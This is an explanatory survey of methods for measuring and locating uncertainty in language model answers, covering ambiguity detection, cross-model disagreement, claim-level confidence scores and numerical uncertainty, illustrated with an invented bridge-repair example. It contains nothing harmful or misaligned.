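An answer that changes when the question is reworded can be a sign of weak knowledge. If a model gives one musical a probability of 0.51 and another 0.49, a small change in wording can reverse their order, and greedy decoding then gives a different answer.

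Paraphrasing can also hide a real ambiguity. A model that paraphrases "What did the repairs cost?" several times may write "How much did it cost to repair the whole bridge?" every time, and the answers will then agree. In *Detect Before You Disambiguate*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this in questions about photographs where the wording could refer to more than one object. They compared a language model's paraphrases with small edits that ignore meaning, such as replacing a word with a synonym. The edits detected ambiguous questions with an AUROC of 0.708, and the paraphrases with 0.637. Answers to ambiguous questions varied less after paraphrasing than when the model answered the original question several times.

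Testing for ambiguity with small edits also produces errors. In one experiment with Gemma 3 27B, Chen and colleagues' method wrongly flagged 46 clear questions as ambiguous. Of these, 22 were counting questions, and the model's answers changed because it was bad at counting. The method also missed 164 ambiguous questions, often because the model kept choosing the same object. On AmbigQA questions with a Wikipedia passage attached, the method's AUROC ranged from 0.50 to 0.63.

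Clarifications are better than paraphrases for testing whether uncertainty comes from an ambiguous question, because they deliberately change the question's meaning. If the model gives a different, stable answer for each reading, the answer depends on the reading. A good paraphrase cannot show this because it leaves every reading open.

### Having a second model read the answers

The content of conflicting answers can show why they conflict. When asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, a model sometimes answered Robert Borden, noting that he served until July, and sometimes Arthur Meighen, noting that he took office in July. The model had the relevant facts, but the question didn't specify which part of the year.

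In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, Nan and colleagues automate this kind of reading. They sample ten answers to each question and keep the question only if the entropy of the answers is above 0.89. They then give all ten answers to a second model, usually OpenAI's o1-mini, and attribute them to a fictional person named Tom. The second model classifies the cause of the differences as an unclear question, Tom's lack of knowledge, or both.

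To check the labels, they clarified every question and sampled ten new answers. Uncertainty should fall most where the second model had blamed the question. This is how much the average entropy fell:

| Dataset | Model | Ambiguity | Both | Knowledge gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | Llama 3 8B | 37.1% | 28.1% | 24.3% |
| AmbigQA | GPT-3.5 | 42.1% | 32.3% | 30.2% |
| OpenBookQA | Llama 3 8B | 67.1% | 53.8% | 51.7% |
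| OpenBookQA | GPT-3.5 | 27.7% | 23.8% | 23.7% |

The order is as expected in all four tests. It was also the same on both datasets when Llama 3 8B diagnosed its own answers, so the result doesn't depend entirely on a stronger second model. But the differences between labels are modest. For GPT-3.5 on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, only four percentage points separate ambiguity from a knowledge gap. The labels are therefore informative on average, but an individual label could easily be wrong.

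Questions with a knowledge gap probably improved for two other reasons. Nan and colleagues selected questions with high entropy, and some had crossed the threshold by chance, so ten new answers to the same wording would have varied less on average. The clarification prompt also asked for conditions or explanations "grounded in real-world facts", so a clarification could supply the missing knowledge. Sampling each question again without a clarification would have shown how much of the fall in entropy was due to chance.

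One of their examples shows how uncertain a label can be. The question is whether slope measures the difference in elevation from the top to the base of a penny, a tower, a pyramid or a box. Six of the ten answers were the tower and four were the pyramid. The second model labeled the wording as the cause, but a lack of knowledge about slope could have produced the same split.

### Supplying the missing knowledge

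For a suspected knowledge gap, the second model also names the missing concept. Nan and colleagues tested this on difficult physics and chemistry questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with ten options per question. They used the concept as a web search query, put a short passage from the results before the question, and sampled new answers. These are the percentages of right answers before and after:

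| Model | Physics | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 28.3 → 34.8 | 30.8 → 35.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 39.4 → 43.5 | 41.7 → 50.0 |
| GPT-4o | 29.6 → 72.2 | 37.0 → 74.1 |
| o1-mini | 50.0 → 70.8 | 52.2 → 56.5 |

GPT-4o's gains are too large to dismiss, but they don't show that the second model named the right concept. Nan and colleagues compared answers with a passage to answers without one, and they report no control with a passage on a different concept. A general page about acids might have helped with a chemistry question even if the diagnosis was wrong. The samples may also be small, since the o1-mini chemistry figures would fit 12 right answers out of 23 without a passage and 13 with one.

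The source of the passage also mattered. With o1-mini's explanation of the concept instead of web passages, GPT-4o's score rose only from 35.7% to 50.0% in physics and from 34.9% to 35.3% in chemistry. The web passages may have helped more because they contained useful information beyond the concept itself.

Even with the passage, the model got many questions wrong. Nan and colleagues inspected 20 uncertain questions in each subject and found that the model got 12 in physics and 11 in chemistry wrong, mostly because of faulty logic or long calculations. For one question about acidity, the second model named "Stoichiometric Calculations in Acid-Base Reactions" as the gap. The mistakes in the ten answers included confusing moles with concentration, picking the wrong limiting reagent and making arithmetic errors. None of the three labels is specifically for this lack of capability, so the system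 would recommend more reading, which wouldn't fix those mistakes.

### Asking other models

When a model's answers barely differ, there is too little disagreement to show where its uncertainty comes from, but the answers can still be wrong. In Taparia and colleagues' trivia experiment, the model was wrong 17% of the time when its answers varied little across both paraphrases and samples. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) reports that as models get larger, mistakes that vary between samples become much rarer, while the number of mistakes that a model repeats every time stays stable or even grows. Different models often repeat different mistakes, though, so a second model can help expose them.

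Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, use this fact. They compare the average similarity among a model's own answers, $S_{\text{own}}$, with the average similarity between its answers and those of other models, $S_{\text{other}}$:

$$\underbrace{1 - S_{\text{other}}}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{1 - S_{\text{own}}}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{S_{\text{own}} - S_{\text{other}}}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

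Suppose the right cost is 1.1 million euros, and two answers have a similarity of 1 if they give the same figure and 0 if they don't:

| The model's answers | Other models' answers | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 4.2 | Never 4.2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always 4.2 | Always 4.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 and 4.2 equally often | Always 1.1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 80% 1.1, 20% 4.2 | Always 1.1 | 0.32 | −0.12 | 0.20 |

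If the model always answers 4.2 and the others never do, the total is as high as possible, although sampling the model alone would show no uncertainty. If every model has learned the same false figure, the total is zero.

The labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are less convincing. If a model splits its answers evenly between 1.1 and 4.2 while the other models all answer correctly, it has a knowledge gap, but its epistemic score is zero. If it gives the right figure 80% of the time, the score is negative. The formula counts variation in a model's own answers as aleatoric whatever the cause, so the epistemic part detects a mistake only when the model's answers agree with each other more than they agree with other models' answers.

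The total is still useful for detecting errors. Hamidieh and colleagues tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks, comparing two answers from each model with ten answers from one. The total had a higher average AUROC than the model's own consistency on every task. The gain was 0.15 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models are now old, but the problem of repeated mistakes remains.

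Gains were smaller on tasks such as TruthfulQA, where a question can have more than one good answer. Models may disagree there because each has given a different valid answer, which also explains why disagreement between models failed on MAQA\*. Disagreement may also mean only that the other models are wrong. Hamidieh and colleagues found that the epistemic part worked best on tasks where the models mostly got the same questions right.

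Ravanbakhsh and colleagues find that as models grow, disagreement between them shrinks more slowly than the error they share. Comparing larger models should therefore reveal a larger fraction of what each one has failed to learn. The finding depends on an estimate of how unpredictable text is for a perfect model, and comparison still cannot detect the shared error.

### Cost, access and assumptions

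The methods differ widely in what they need. The answer counts below are those in the experiments, and for clarification ensembling they come from Walha and colleagues' comparison:

| Method | Answers per question | What it needs | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarification ensembling | Up to 100: ten for each of up to ten clarifications | The model's text and a model that writes clarifications | Clarifications miss a reading or change the question |
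| Spectral Uncertainty | Up to 100, as above | The same, plus an embedding model | Answers that look similar differ in an important detail |
| Paraphrases, copies and samples | 15, after training five copies | The model's weights and token probabilities | Copies share the same gaps, and paraphrases measure wording |
| Reading the disagreement | 10, plus one or two readings by a second model | The model's text | The second model picks the wrong cause |
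| Cross-model disagreement | 10: two from each of five models | Text from several comparable models | Models share a mistake or give different valid answers |

An assistant that has to reply within a second could not run most of these methods on every question. Having a second model read ten answers adds the least work, because many systems already sample repeatedly to get a confidence score. Clarification takes the most extra work, but it is the only one of these methods that directly tests whether the reading of the question matters, so it is best kept for questions where a wrong reading would have serious consequences.

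Combining some methods can also reveal problems that one method alone would miss. If the model always says that the repairs cost 4.2 million euros, clarifying the question can show whether the model had assumed it was about the whole bridge, and asking other models can show whether they give the same figure. Neither check requires the model's original answers to vary. If the clarified answers are stable and the other models agree on the figures for both readings, the remaining risk is mainly a mistake that all the models share, which a search might still find.

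Nearly all of these methods could go wrong when a question contains a false premise. If the Ostrel Bridge never closed and a user asks when it did, every clarification of the question may still assume a closure, and asking other models may only produce more dates. Only the prompt for Nan and colleagues' second model covers this possibility, by listing incorrect background information as one way for a question to be "unclear or misleading". But the label is the same as for an ambiguous question, so a system that acts on it will ask the user which closure they mean.

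## How can uncertainty be assigned to separate claims and details?

The methods for inferring a source of uncertainty mostly work on short questions with short answers. To warn the user about the repair cost in the Ostrel Bridge answer, a system first has to separate that claim from the other three.

*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual pipeline. A program splits the answer into sentences or claims and gives each one a confidence score. It can then average the scores, flag the low-scoring sentences or claims, or remove them and have a language model rewrite the answer from the rest.

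### Splitting the answer

Suppose the model wrote: "The Ostrel Bridge was unsafe and closed in March 2019. The cracks were in the eastern pier, and repairs cost 4.2 million euros." The table uses the earlier confidences, treats the claims as independent, and removes every unit below 0.5:

| Split | Unit | Confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| By sentence | First sentence | 0.93 | Keep |
| By sentence | Second sentence | 0.15 | Remove |
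| By claim | The bridge was unsafe | 0.98 | Keep |
| By claim | It closed in March 2019 | 0.95 | Keep |
| By claim | The cracks were in the eastern pier | 0.90 | Keep |
| By claim | Repairs cost 4.2 million euros | 0.17 | Remove |

Splitting the answer by sentence removes the detail about the pier, which is probably right, along with the cost. If the program split the answer more finely and also listed "The bridge has an eastern pier" and "The city repaired the bridge", at 0.99 each, the average would rise from 0.75 to 0.83 even though the answer stayed the same.

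The choice of unit matters just as much in real answers. In a study by Bouchard and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote biographies in which 72% of the claims were right but only 46% of the sentences were, because one wrong claim makes the whole sentence wrong. Sentences contained about five claims on average, so if mistakes were independent, only about 20% of sentences would have been right. The actual share was higher probably because mistakes cluster in certain sentences, though variation in sentence length and lenient grading could explain part of the difference.

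Units can also be too small. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes a single token as too small to carry meaning. If the correct cost is 4.2 million euros and the answer gives 4.7 million, the "4" is the same in both, but the claim is wrong.

Language models are usually used to split an answer into claims, but they sometimes leave several details in one claim. *IUQ* (2026) gives the example of "Nobuhiro was born in 1976, in Osaka, Japan", which a model could return as one claim although the year and the place can be wrong separately. A program that highlights doubtful text must also match each claim to the words it came from. In *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues could not match about 5% of one model's claims, because ChatGPT either gave no match or used words that were not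 in the original answer.

### Checking a claim against other answers

One way to score a claim is to ask the original question again several times and measure how far the new answers support the claim. For a claim $s$ and new answers $y_1, \dots, y_m$, the score is

$$c(s) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} p_e(y_j, s)$$

where $p_e(y_j, s)$ is the probability that answer $y_j$ implies the claim, as judged by a small model trained for that purpose. Only the original answer needs splitting.

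A new answer may not mention the claim. Suppose that two of ten new answers put the cost of the repairs at 4.2 million euros, three give other figures, and five don't mention the cost. The claim then scores about 0.2, because only two answers support it. A version of the score that penalises only contradictions would give about 0.7. Bouchard and colleagues found that the first version worked better in all ten of their pairings of model and dataset. This suggests that a claim the model seldom repeats is more likely to be wrong, even when no other answer contradicts it. The drawback is that a true but obscure detail also gets a low score.

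A more elaborate version collects every distinct claim from all the answers, links each claim to the answers that support it, and scores the claim by how central it is in the resulting network. Because the claims come from all the answers, a rewritten answer can include facts that the original left out.

### Asking a new question about each claim

Farquhar and colleagues considered regenerating each sentence of a biography and computing semantic entropy over the results. But a model may write about the person's family one time and their profession the next, so the sentences differ even if it can reliably state both facts correctly.

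Instead, they turn each claim into questions that it might answer. The model answers each question three more times, and they compute the semantic entropy over these answers plus the original claim. The claim's score is the average over its questions. For the bridge, the question might be "What did the Ostrel Bridge repairs cost?" If the new answers are 4.2, 1.1 and 3.5 million euros, two of the four figures agree, and the entropy is

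$$-(0.5 \ln 0.5 + 0.25 \ln 0.25 + 0.25 \ln 0.25) \approx 1.04$$

The maximum entropy for four answers is 1.39. If all three new answers about the cracks name the eastern pier, the entropy for that claim is zero.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this method on 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people who had a Wikipedia page but little else written about them online. The method distinguished false claims from true ones better than two methods based on asking the model whether a claim is true.

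Good questions are harder to write for very small claims. Bouchard and colleagues use the example "Katherine Ryan was an actor." The question "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several right answers, because she is also a comedian and a writer, so varied answers don't indicate a mistake. "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" has one right answer, but the question contains it. A larger claim that lists all her professions avoids both problems, since the full list is the only right answer. Farquhar and colleagues used larger claims, which may be why the method worked better for them.

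### Claim-conditioned probability

Both of these methods need extra answers. Claim-conditioned probability, from Fadeeva and colleagues, uses the probabilities the model computed while writing the original answer. A word can have a low probability because the model could have mentioned a different fact, worded the same fact differently, or given a different version of the fact. Only the last is relevant to whether the claim is true.

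For each word, the method takes the ten most probable candidates at that position, including the word itself. A small entailment model compares the claim as written with the version that each candidate would produce. A candidate that implies the original has the same meaning, and one that contradicts it is a rival version of the fact. The method ignores the others, on the grounds that they would have led to a different kind of claim. For the word $x_j$,

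$$\mathrm{CCP}(x_j) = \frac{\sum_{k\,\in\,\text{same meaning}} P(x_j^k \mid x_{<j})}{\sum_{k\,\in\,\text{same meaning or contradiction}} P(x_j^k \mid x_{<j})}$$

where $x_j^k$ is the $k$-th candidate and $x_{<j}$ is the text before it. Suppose the model has written "The cracks were in the" and continues with "eastern":

| Candidate | Probability | Relation to "eastern" |
|---|---|---|
| eastern | 0.42 | Same meaning |
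| east | 0.12 | Same meaning |
| western | 0.06 | Contradiction |
| concrete | 0.40 | Neither |

The plain probability of "eastern" is only 0.42, but its claim-conditioned probability is (0.42 + 0.12) / (0.42 + 0.12 + 0.06), or 0.90. Most of the apparent doubt was about whether to mention the location or the material. For the cost, if the model gives "4.2" a probability of 0.17 and nine other figures share the rest, every alternative contradicts "4.2", so its claim-conditioned probability is also 0.17. The confidence in a claim is the product of its words' claim-conditioned probabilities, with function words such as "the" counting as 1.

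Fadeeva and colleagues tested the method on biographies of 100 famous people. For three open models, its AUROC was 0.66 to 0.71, compared with 0.59 to 0.64 for the plain probability of the claim's words. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the figures were 0.58 and 0.54. The labels came from FactScore, an automatic tool that checks claims against Wikipedia. On a sample of 100 claims, it matched human judgement 77.2% of the time. Using the human labels for that sample, the AUROC was 0.78 for the method and 0.67 for plain probability. Errors in the automatic labels may therefore make the method look less useful than it is, though only about 30 of the 100 claims were false.

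The scoring added just 3% to 8% to the time needed to write the biographies, not counting the splitting and matching. But it needs the probabilities of several alternative words, which some commercial models don't provide.

### How the methods compare

Bouchard and colleagues compared methods that need only the model's text, which excludes claim-conditioned probability. Five models (Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and Llama 4 Maverick) each wrote 500 biographies and answered 400 questions about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. For each question, the model wrote an original answer and ten more. Gemini 2.5 Flash split the answers into claims and graded each claim against Wikipedia.

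The table gives the range of AUROC across the five models for the best version of each method. The last column shows the compute needed for an answer with 25 claims in five sentences, calculated with their formulas.

| Method | Biographies | Science and geography | Extra model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims, support in other answers | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 | 11 |
| Claims, network of answers | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.72 | 31 |
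| Claims, new questions | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 | 176 |
| Sentences, support in other answers | 0.65–0.72 | 0.57–0.67 | 10 |

Checking claims against other answers is the best default. It came within 0.01 of the top score in all ten pairings with about a third as many model calls as the network method, and using more than five extra answers barely improved its score. The models' stated confidence did worse than both leading methods but better than the method that uses new questions.

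When Bouchard and colleagues removed the least confident half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, accuracy rose from 0.72 to about 0.90. Of every 100 claims, this kept about 45 right ones and 5 wrong ones, and removed about 27 right ones and 23 wrong ones, so more than half of the removed claims were true. Flagging the doubtful claims instead would let readers decide whether to trust them. Bouchard and colleagues warn that removal can make an answer look more certain than it should, so their software also reports the original answer and the score of every claim.

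The scores are more useful for ranking than as probabilities. Most were at best moderately calibrated, so a developer would need labelled examples to decide which score is low enough to justify a check.

### Finding the mistake within one answer

An AUROC for a whole dataset can be high even if the scores don't distinguish right claims from wrong ones within any answer. Suppose a model writes one answer with ten claims about a famous bridge, nine of them right, and another with ten claims about an obscure bridge, nine of them wrong. If every claim about the famous bridge gets a score of 0.9 and every claim about the obscure one gets 0.2, the AUROC across all twenty claims is 0.90. Within each answer it is 0.5, because all ten claims have the same score.

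Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) distinguish these two measures in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*. Bouchard and colleagues and Fadeeva and colleagues seem to report pooled figures. If so, their results partly reflect which people the models know well.

Amit and colleagues also avoid unreliable graders by using tasks with a single correct long answer, such as multiplying two matrices. They tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, mainly with scores based on token probabilities. The scores often failed to separate right from wrong entries in a matrix, even when they could rank whole rows. Reasoning before answering made the models more accurate but made their confidence worse at ranking.

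This seems to conflict with Bouchard and colleagues' finding that claims are easier to score than sentences, but the tests differ. Each matrix entry is the result of a calculation, and most of the scores in the matrix tests come from the probabilities in a single answer, while Bouchard and colleagues' best methods compare several answers. Smaller units therefore aren't always easier or harder to score.

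Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025), in *HalluEntity*, tested even smaller units of factual text. They divided 157 biographies by ChatGPT into 18,785 "entities", which are words or short phrases such as "American" or "December 18, 1949", and labelled 15% of them wrong. These are the AUROC values for five scores computed with Llama 3 8B:

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Plain probability | 0.57 |
| Entropy of the next token | 0.57 |
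| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.57 |
| SAR, which gives more weight to words that affect the sentence's meaning | 0.67 |
| Focus, which scores only keywords and carries doubt forward from earlier words | 0.78 |

Even Focus was not precise. At its best threshold, only 38% of the entities it flagged were wrong, and it missed about a third of the wrong ones. One reason it flagged correct entities is that a list can be in any order. When a biography correctly names three of an actress's films, each title can have a low probability because the model could have named another of her films at that point.

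The test put claim-conditioned probability at a disadvantage because ChatGPT wrote the biographies, but Yeh and colleagues took the probabilities from other models. Fadeeva and colleagues had rejected that approach because such probabilities may not reflect the original model's uncertainty. The test also favoured Focus, which ignores words such as "he" and "on", because those words always counted as correct. The low values still show that it is risky to highlight individual words using another model's token probabilities.

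Yeh and colleagues suggest also using the model's internal states. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) uses probes, small classifiers that take the model's activations as input, to score each token.

### Do details fail more often than main claims?

Details probably fail more often, but the evidence is limited. In the biographies that Yeh and colleagues labelled, 36% of numbers were wrong, against 13% of personal names. The error rate was 9% for the first six words of a sentence and 36% for the last six. Dates and places often come late in a sentence, so the pattern fits the idea that details are less reliable. But sentences in biographies usually start with "he", "she" or the name the user supplied, which are hard to get wrong.

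Other studies describe the same kind of mistake but don't measure how often it occurs in each kind of claim. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) lists "High-level concepts correct but details wrong" among the errors that experts found in answers to scholarly questions. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a collection of 4,000 Arabic answers, has a category for details more specific than the evidence allows. Of its 1,789 answers with an error, 78% had only one wrong passage, though that passage could contain the main claim.

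None of these studies compares the error rates of main and supporting claims. A proper test would compare them within the same answer, because a model that knows little about a subject may get both kinds wrong.

### How an early mistake spreads

A model computes each token's probability from the text it has already written, whether or not that text is true. Suppose it gives "2019" a probability of 0.6 as the year a bridge closed, and then writes that repairs began "later that year" with a probability of 0.95. If both probabilities are accurate and the second claim can be right only if the year is, the second claim's chance of being right is 0.6 × 0.95, or 0.57, even though its token probability is still 0.95. *Unconditional Truthfulness* (2024) describes this gap and tries to correct it by estimating how much each token depends on the previous one.

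In an example from Yeh and colleagues, ChatGPT wrote that the footballer Fernandinho moved to "Ukrainian club Shakhtar Donetsk in 2005". Plain probability assigned little uncertainty to the later words, but Focus detected the mistake by linking them to "Ukrainian club". Carrying doubt forward in this way also led Focus to raise more false alarms towards the ends of sentences.

Amit and colleagues corrupted parts of an answer and let the model continue, to separate the effect of earlier mistakes from the effect of length. Later accuracy depended mainly on how much of the whole preceding answer was right, and less on the part just before. A longer preceding answer also reduced accuracy, but only up to a point. This may help explain why Fadeeva and colleagues found a smaller share of supported claims in longer biographies, though they suggest a simpler reason, that models start with the facts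 they know best.

Mistakes can also start in the reasoning that some models write before an answer. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* measures uncertainty at every token of that reasoning and summarises how it changes, for example by its average near the start and its overall slope. In five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, uncertainty usually fell less when the reasoning led to a wrong answer. A simple classifier used these features to predict whether the final answer to a school mathematics problem was right, with an AUROC of up to 0.807. With only the first 300 tokens, it reached 0.801. Its performance varied on logic puzzles, with AUROCs from 0.519 to 0.799.

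Predicting that an answer will be wrong is easier than finding the step that caused the error. In one case, Qwen 3 was asked how much more likely one die result was than another. It correctly calculated probabilities of 50% and 25%, then considered whether the question asked for their difference or their ratio. It chose the ratio and answered 200%, but the expected answer was 25%. At that choice, one measure of uncertainty rose to about 2.4 times the average of the surrounding text. But the measure also peaked in many other places, and the largest peaks came at the start of the reasoning and at the heading for the final answer, where nothing had gone wrong.

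### Omissions and repeated mistakes

A claim score covers only what the answer says. If the Ostrel answer gave only the reason for the closure, its one claim would score 0.98, although the user might also need to know that the bridge had reopened. Removing doubtful claims can make such omissions worse.

*Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) measures omissions by collecting facts from sources such as Wikipedia, rating the importance of each, and checking which ones the answer includes. The six models tested covered highly important facts better than the full set of facts. This is evidence about what models leave out, but it doesn't show that the details they include are less accurate.

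The absolute figures from Jafari and colleagues should be read with caution. They found support for only 13% of the claims in GPT-4o mini's biographies, while Bouchard and colleagues found support for 65% with the same model. Jafari and colleagues compared claims with the documents their search retrieved and counted a claim as unsupported if those documents did not mention it. The large difference between the two results suggests that the choice of claims and evidence can matter more than the choice of score.

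All three ways of scoring a claim miss mistakes that a model repeats consistently, as semantic entropy does for a whole answer. Claim-conditioned probability needs no extra answers, but it also misses these mistakes because the model gives the wrong word a high probability. Similarly, in the reasoning experiments, an estimate of how well the training data supported the final answer was usually higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

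### From location to source

If all three methods flag the repair cost as uncertain, the user knows which claim to doubt but not why. Claim-conditioned probability removes uncertainty about wording and about which fact to mention, but the remaining uncertainty can come from either a knowledge gap or an ambiguous question. In the die problem, too, the researchers had to read the text to find out that the model was choosing between two interpretations, because the peak in uncertainty did not show this.

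Knowing which claim is uncertain reduces the computation needed to find out why. Clarification ensembling can take up to 100 answers per question, so running it on every claim in a 25-claim answer could take 2,500. A system could instead run it only on a question about the repair cost. That question would have to be as vague as the user's, because "What did it cost to repair the whole bridge?" would remove the ambiguity the system is meant to detect.

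## How should uncertainty about numbers be measured and reported?

The doubtful claim in the Ostrel answer is a number, and a number can be nearly right. If the repairs cost 4.3 million euros, "4.2 million" is close enough for most purposes, while "42 million" is seriously misleading. A score based only on exact matches counts both answers as equally wrong.

### From tokens to values

A model usually writes a number as several tokens, and models split numbers differently. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen and early Llama models use one token per digit, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models have a token for every number of up to three digits.

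Suppose a model writes the cost of repairs as "4", ".", "2" and "million", with probabilities of 0.55, 0.95, 0.30 and 0.96. None of these is the probability that the repairs cost 4.2 million. The 0.55 is only the probability of writing "4" first, which could begin 4.2 million, 42 million or 400,000. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) points out that the tokens that determine a number's size, such as the decimal point, often come late.

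The last token matters because "4.2" is also the start of "4.25". Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, had the same problem with "1" and "17", and solved it by including the probability that the model stops after the number. Here "million" ends the number, and the product of all four probabilities is 0.15. The model could also have written "4,200,000". If that spelling has a probability of 0.02, the total probability of the value 4.2 million is 0.17.

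The geometric mean of the token probabilities, the usual correction for long answers, can hide a model's uncertainty about a number. If a model splits "4,200,000" into five tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 1, 0.3, 1 and 1, the string has a probability of 0.15 but a geometric mean of 0.68. The commas and final zeros raise the mean because they are certain once the model has written the tokens before them.

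Often the probability of a range is more useful. For a cost rounded to 4.2 million, it is the sum over every figure from 4.15 up to 4.25 million. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels*, compute such sums without listing every figure. Their model writes all numbers with the same number of digits, so a cost in steps of 10,000 euros might run from 415 to 424. Each of these numbers starts with 41 and ends in 5 to 9, or starts with 42 and ends in 0 to 4:

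$$P(415\text{–}424) = P(4)\,\big[P(1\mid 4)\,P(5\text{–}9\mid 41) + P(2\mid 4)\,P(0\text{–}4\mid 42)\big]$$

With made-up values, this might be 0.6 × (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9), or about 0.22. The calculation needs only the token probabilities along the two ends of the range, no matter how many numbers lie between them.

### Ten repair costs

Someone who can see only a model's text can estimate its uncertainty by asking the same question repeatedly. Suppose ten answers about the Ostrel repairs give these costs, in millions of euros: 3.8, 3.9, 4.0, 4.1, 4.2, 4.2, 4.3, 4.5, 4.6 and 42. One of the two 4.2 answers is written "4.2 million" and the other "4,200,000".

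If a program compares the answers as strings, no two match, and the agreement score is 0.1. Converting the answers to the same format raises the score to 0.2. Programs that group answers by meaning also need this step. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports that standard entailment models often separate "20" from "twenty" but may treat 20 December 1988 and 19 December 1988 as the same date. The paper addresses this by writing all numbers as digits and all dates in one format before grouping.

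The model is fairly consistent about the size of the bill, even though an agreement of 0.2 still looks like guesswork. The median is 4.2, and dropping the lowest and highest answers leaves an 80% interval of 3.9 to 4.6. The answer of 42 pulls the mean up to 7.96, which is far from every answer. Since 42 is exactly ten times the median, a misplaced decimal point is a likely explanation.

The table compares these answers with two other invented sets:

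| Ten answers, in millions of euros | Exact-match agreement | Semantic entropy | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8, 3.9, 4.0, 4.1, 4.2, 4.2, 4.3, 4.5, 4.6, 42 | 0.2 | 2.16 | 4.2 | 3.9–4.6 |
| 0.3, 0.9, 1.1, 2.5, 4.2, 4.2, 7, 12, 18, 60 | 0.2 | 2.16 | 4.2 | 0.9–18 |
| 1.1 five times, 4.2 five times | 0.5 | 0.69 | 2.65 | 1.1–4.2 |

Only the interval distinguishes the first set from the second, in which the answers barely agree on the order of magnitude. In the third set, the median is a cost that appears in none of the answers, and the interval hides that there are only two candidates. A report should list the two separately, since one may be the cost of the pier and the other the cost of the whole bridge.

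The best single number to report depends on how much worse a large error is than a small one. *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* (2024) explains that the most probable answer is best if only an exact match counts, while the median is best if the penalty grows in proportion to the size of the error.

Ten answers are also too few for a reliable 80% interval. Sorted by size, they leave eleven gaps where the next answer could fall, counting the two beyond the extremes, and each gap is equally likely (ignoring ties). Dropping the lowest and highest answers gives an interval that spans only seven of these gaps, so it has a 64% chance of containing the next answer. With 100 answers, the number Piskorz and colleagues drew for each input, dropping ten from each end raises the chance to 78%.

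Even then, the interval describes only the model's answers, which can agree because the model is biased towards one number. When Ansari asked for a random whole number from 1 to 30, one small instruction-tuned Gemma model gave 17 a probability of 1.000 in one set-up. Ten samples would all have been 17, giving an interval of zero width. The experiment didn't test whether such biases also affect a model's guesses about facts.

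### Why a figure may be doubtful

A wide interval can have several causes, and each needs a different response:

| Cause | Example | Likely sign | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor recall | The model half remembers the cost | Answers scatter, even for a precise question | Looking up the accounts |
| Wrong unit | 4.2 thousand instead of 4.2 million | Answers differ by a factor of 10, 1,000 or an exchange rate | Checking the unit in the source |
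| Ambiguous date or definition | The pier or the whole bridge, before or after tax | A few tight groups of answers | Asking the user |
| Arithmetic | The model adds the invoices wrongly | The invoices agree but the totals differ | A calculator |
| Rounding | 4, 4.2 and 4.23 million | The figures agree once rounded alike | Stating the precision |
| Disputed quantity | The city says 4.2 million and its auditor 5.0 million | Each figure has its own source | Reporting both, with their sources |

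These signs are only clues. A model with poor recall may also hesitate between two figures, which looks like an ambiguous definition.

Mistakes with units can cause enormous errors. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) asked models to describe their uncertainty about a statistic as a probability distribution. One of the available distributions requires the natural logarithm of the median, so a model that enters 30 for a price of 30 dollars has put the median at about 10 trillion dollars. The prompt warns against this mistake and against writing 3,500,000 in a field that is already in millions, but the study still excluded Llama 3.1 8B from its main results because the model got units wrong.

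Models can mix up dates when similar figures exist for several years. *Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that accuracy on questions about US company filings fell by 18.6% when the questions moved from a single document to one company's filings over several years, and that models confused periods more often. Definitions can matter even more. In *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026), GPT-5.1 was asked for Montreal's population in 2027. It gave a range of 4.52 to 4.96 million for the metropolitan area and a separate forecast for the city, which was more useful than a single range wide enough to cover both.

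Arithmetic has become a smaller problem because commercial models have improved and often use a calculator, although *Close enough?* (2026) notes that they still make mistakes. When a model shows its working, a grader can find the faulty step, but a figure recalled from memory has no steps to check. *From Scores to Steps* (2025) grades medical calculations step by step, with separate checks including unit conversion, arithmetic and rounding.

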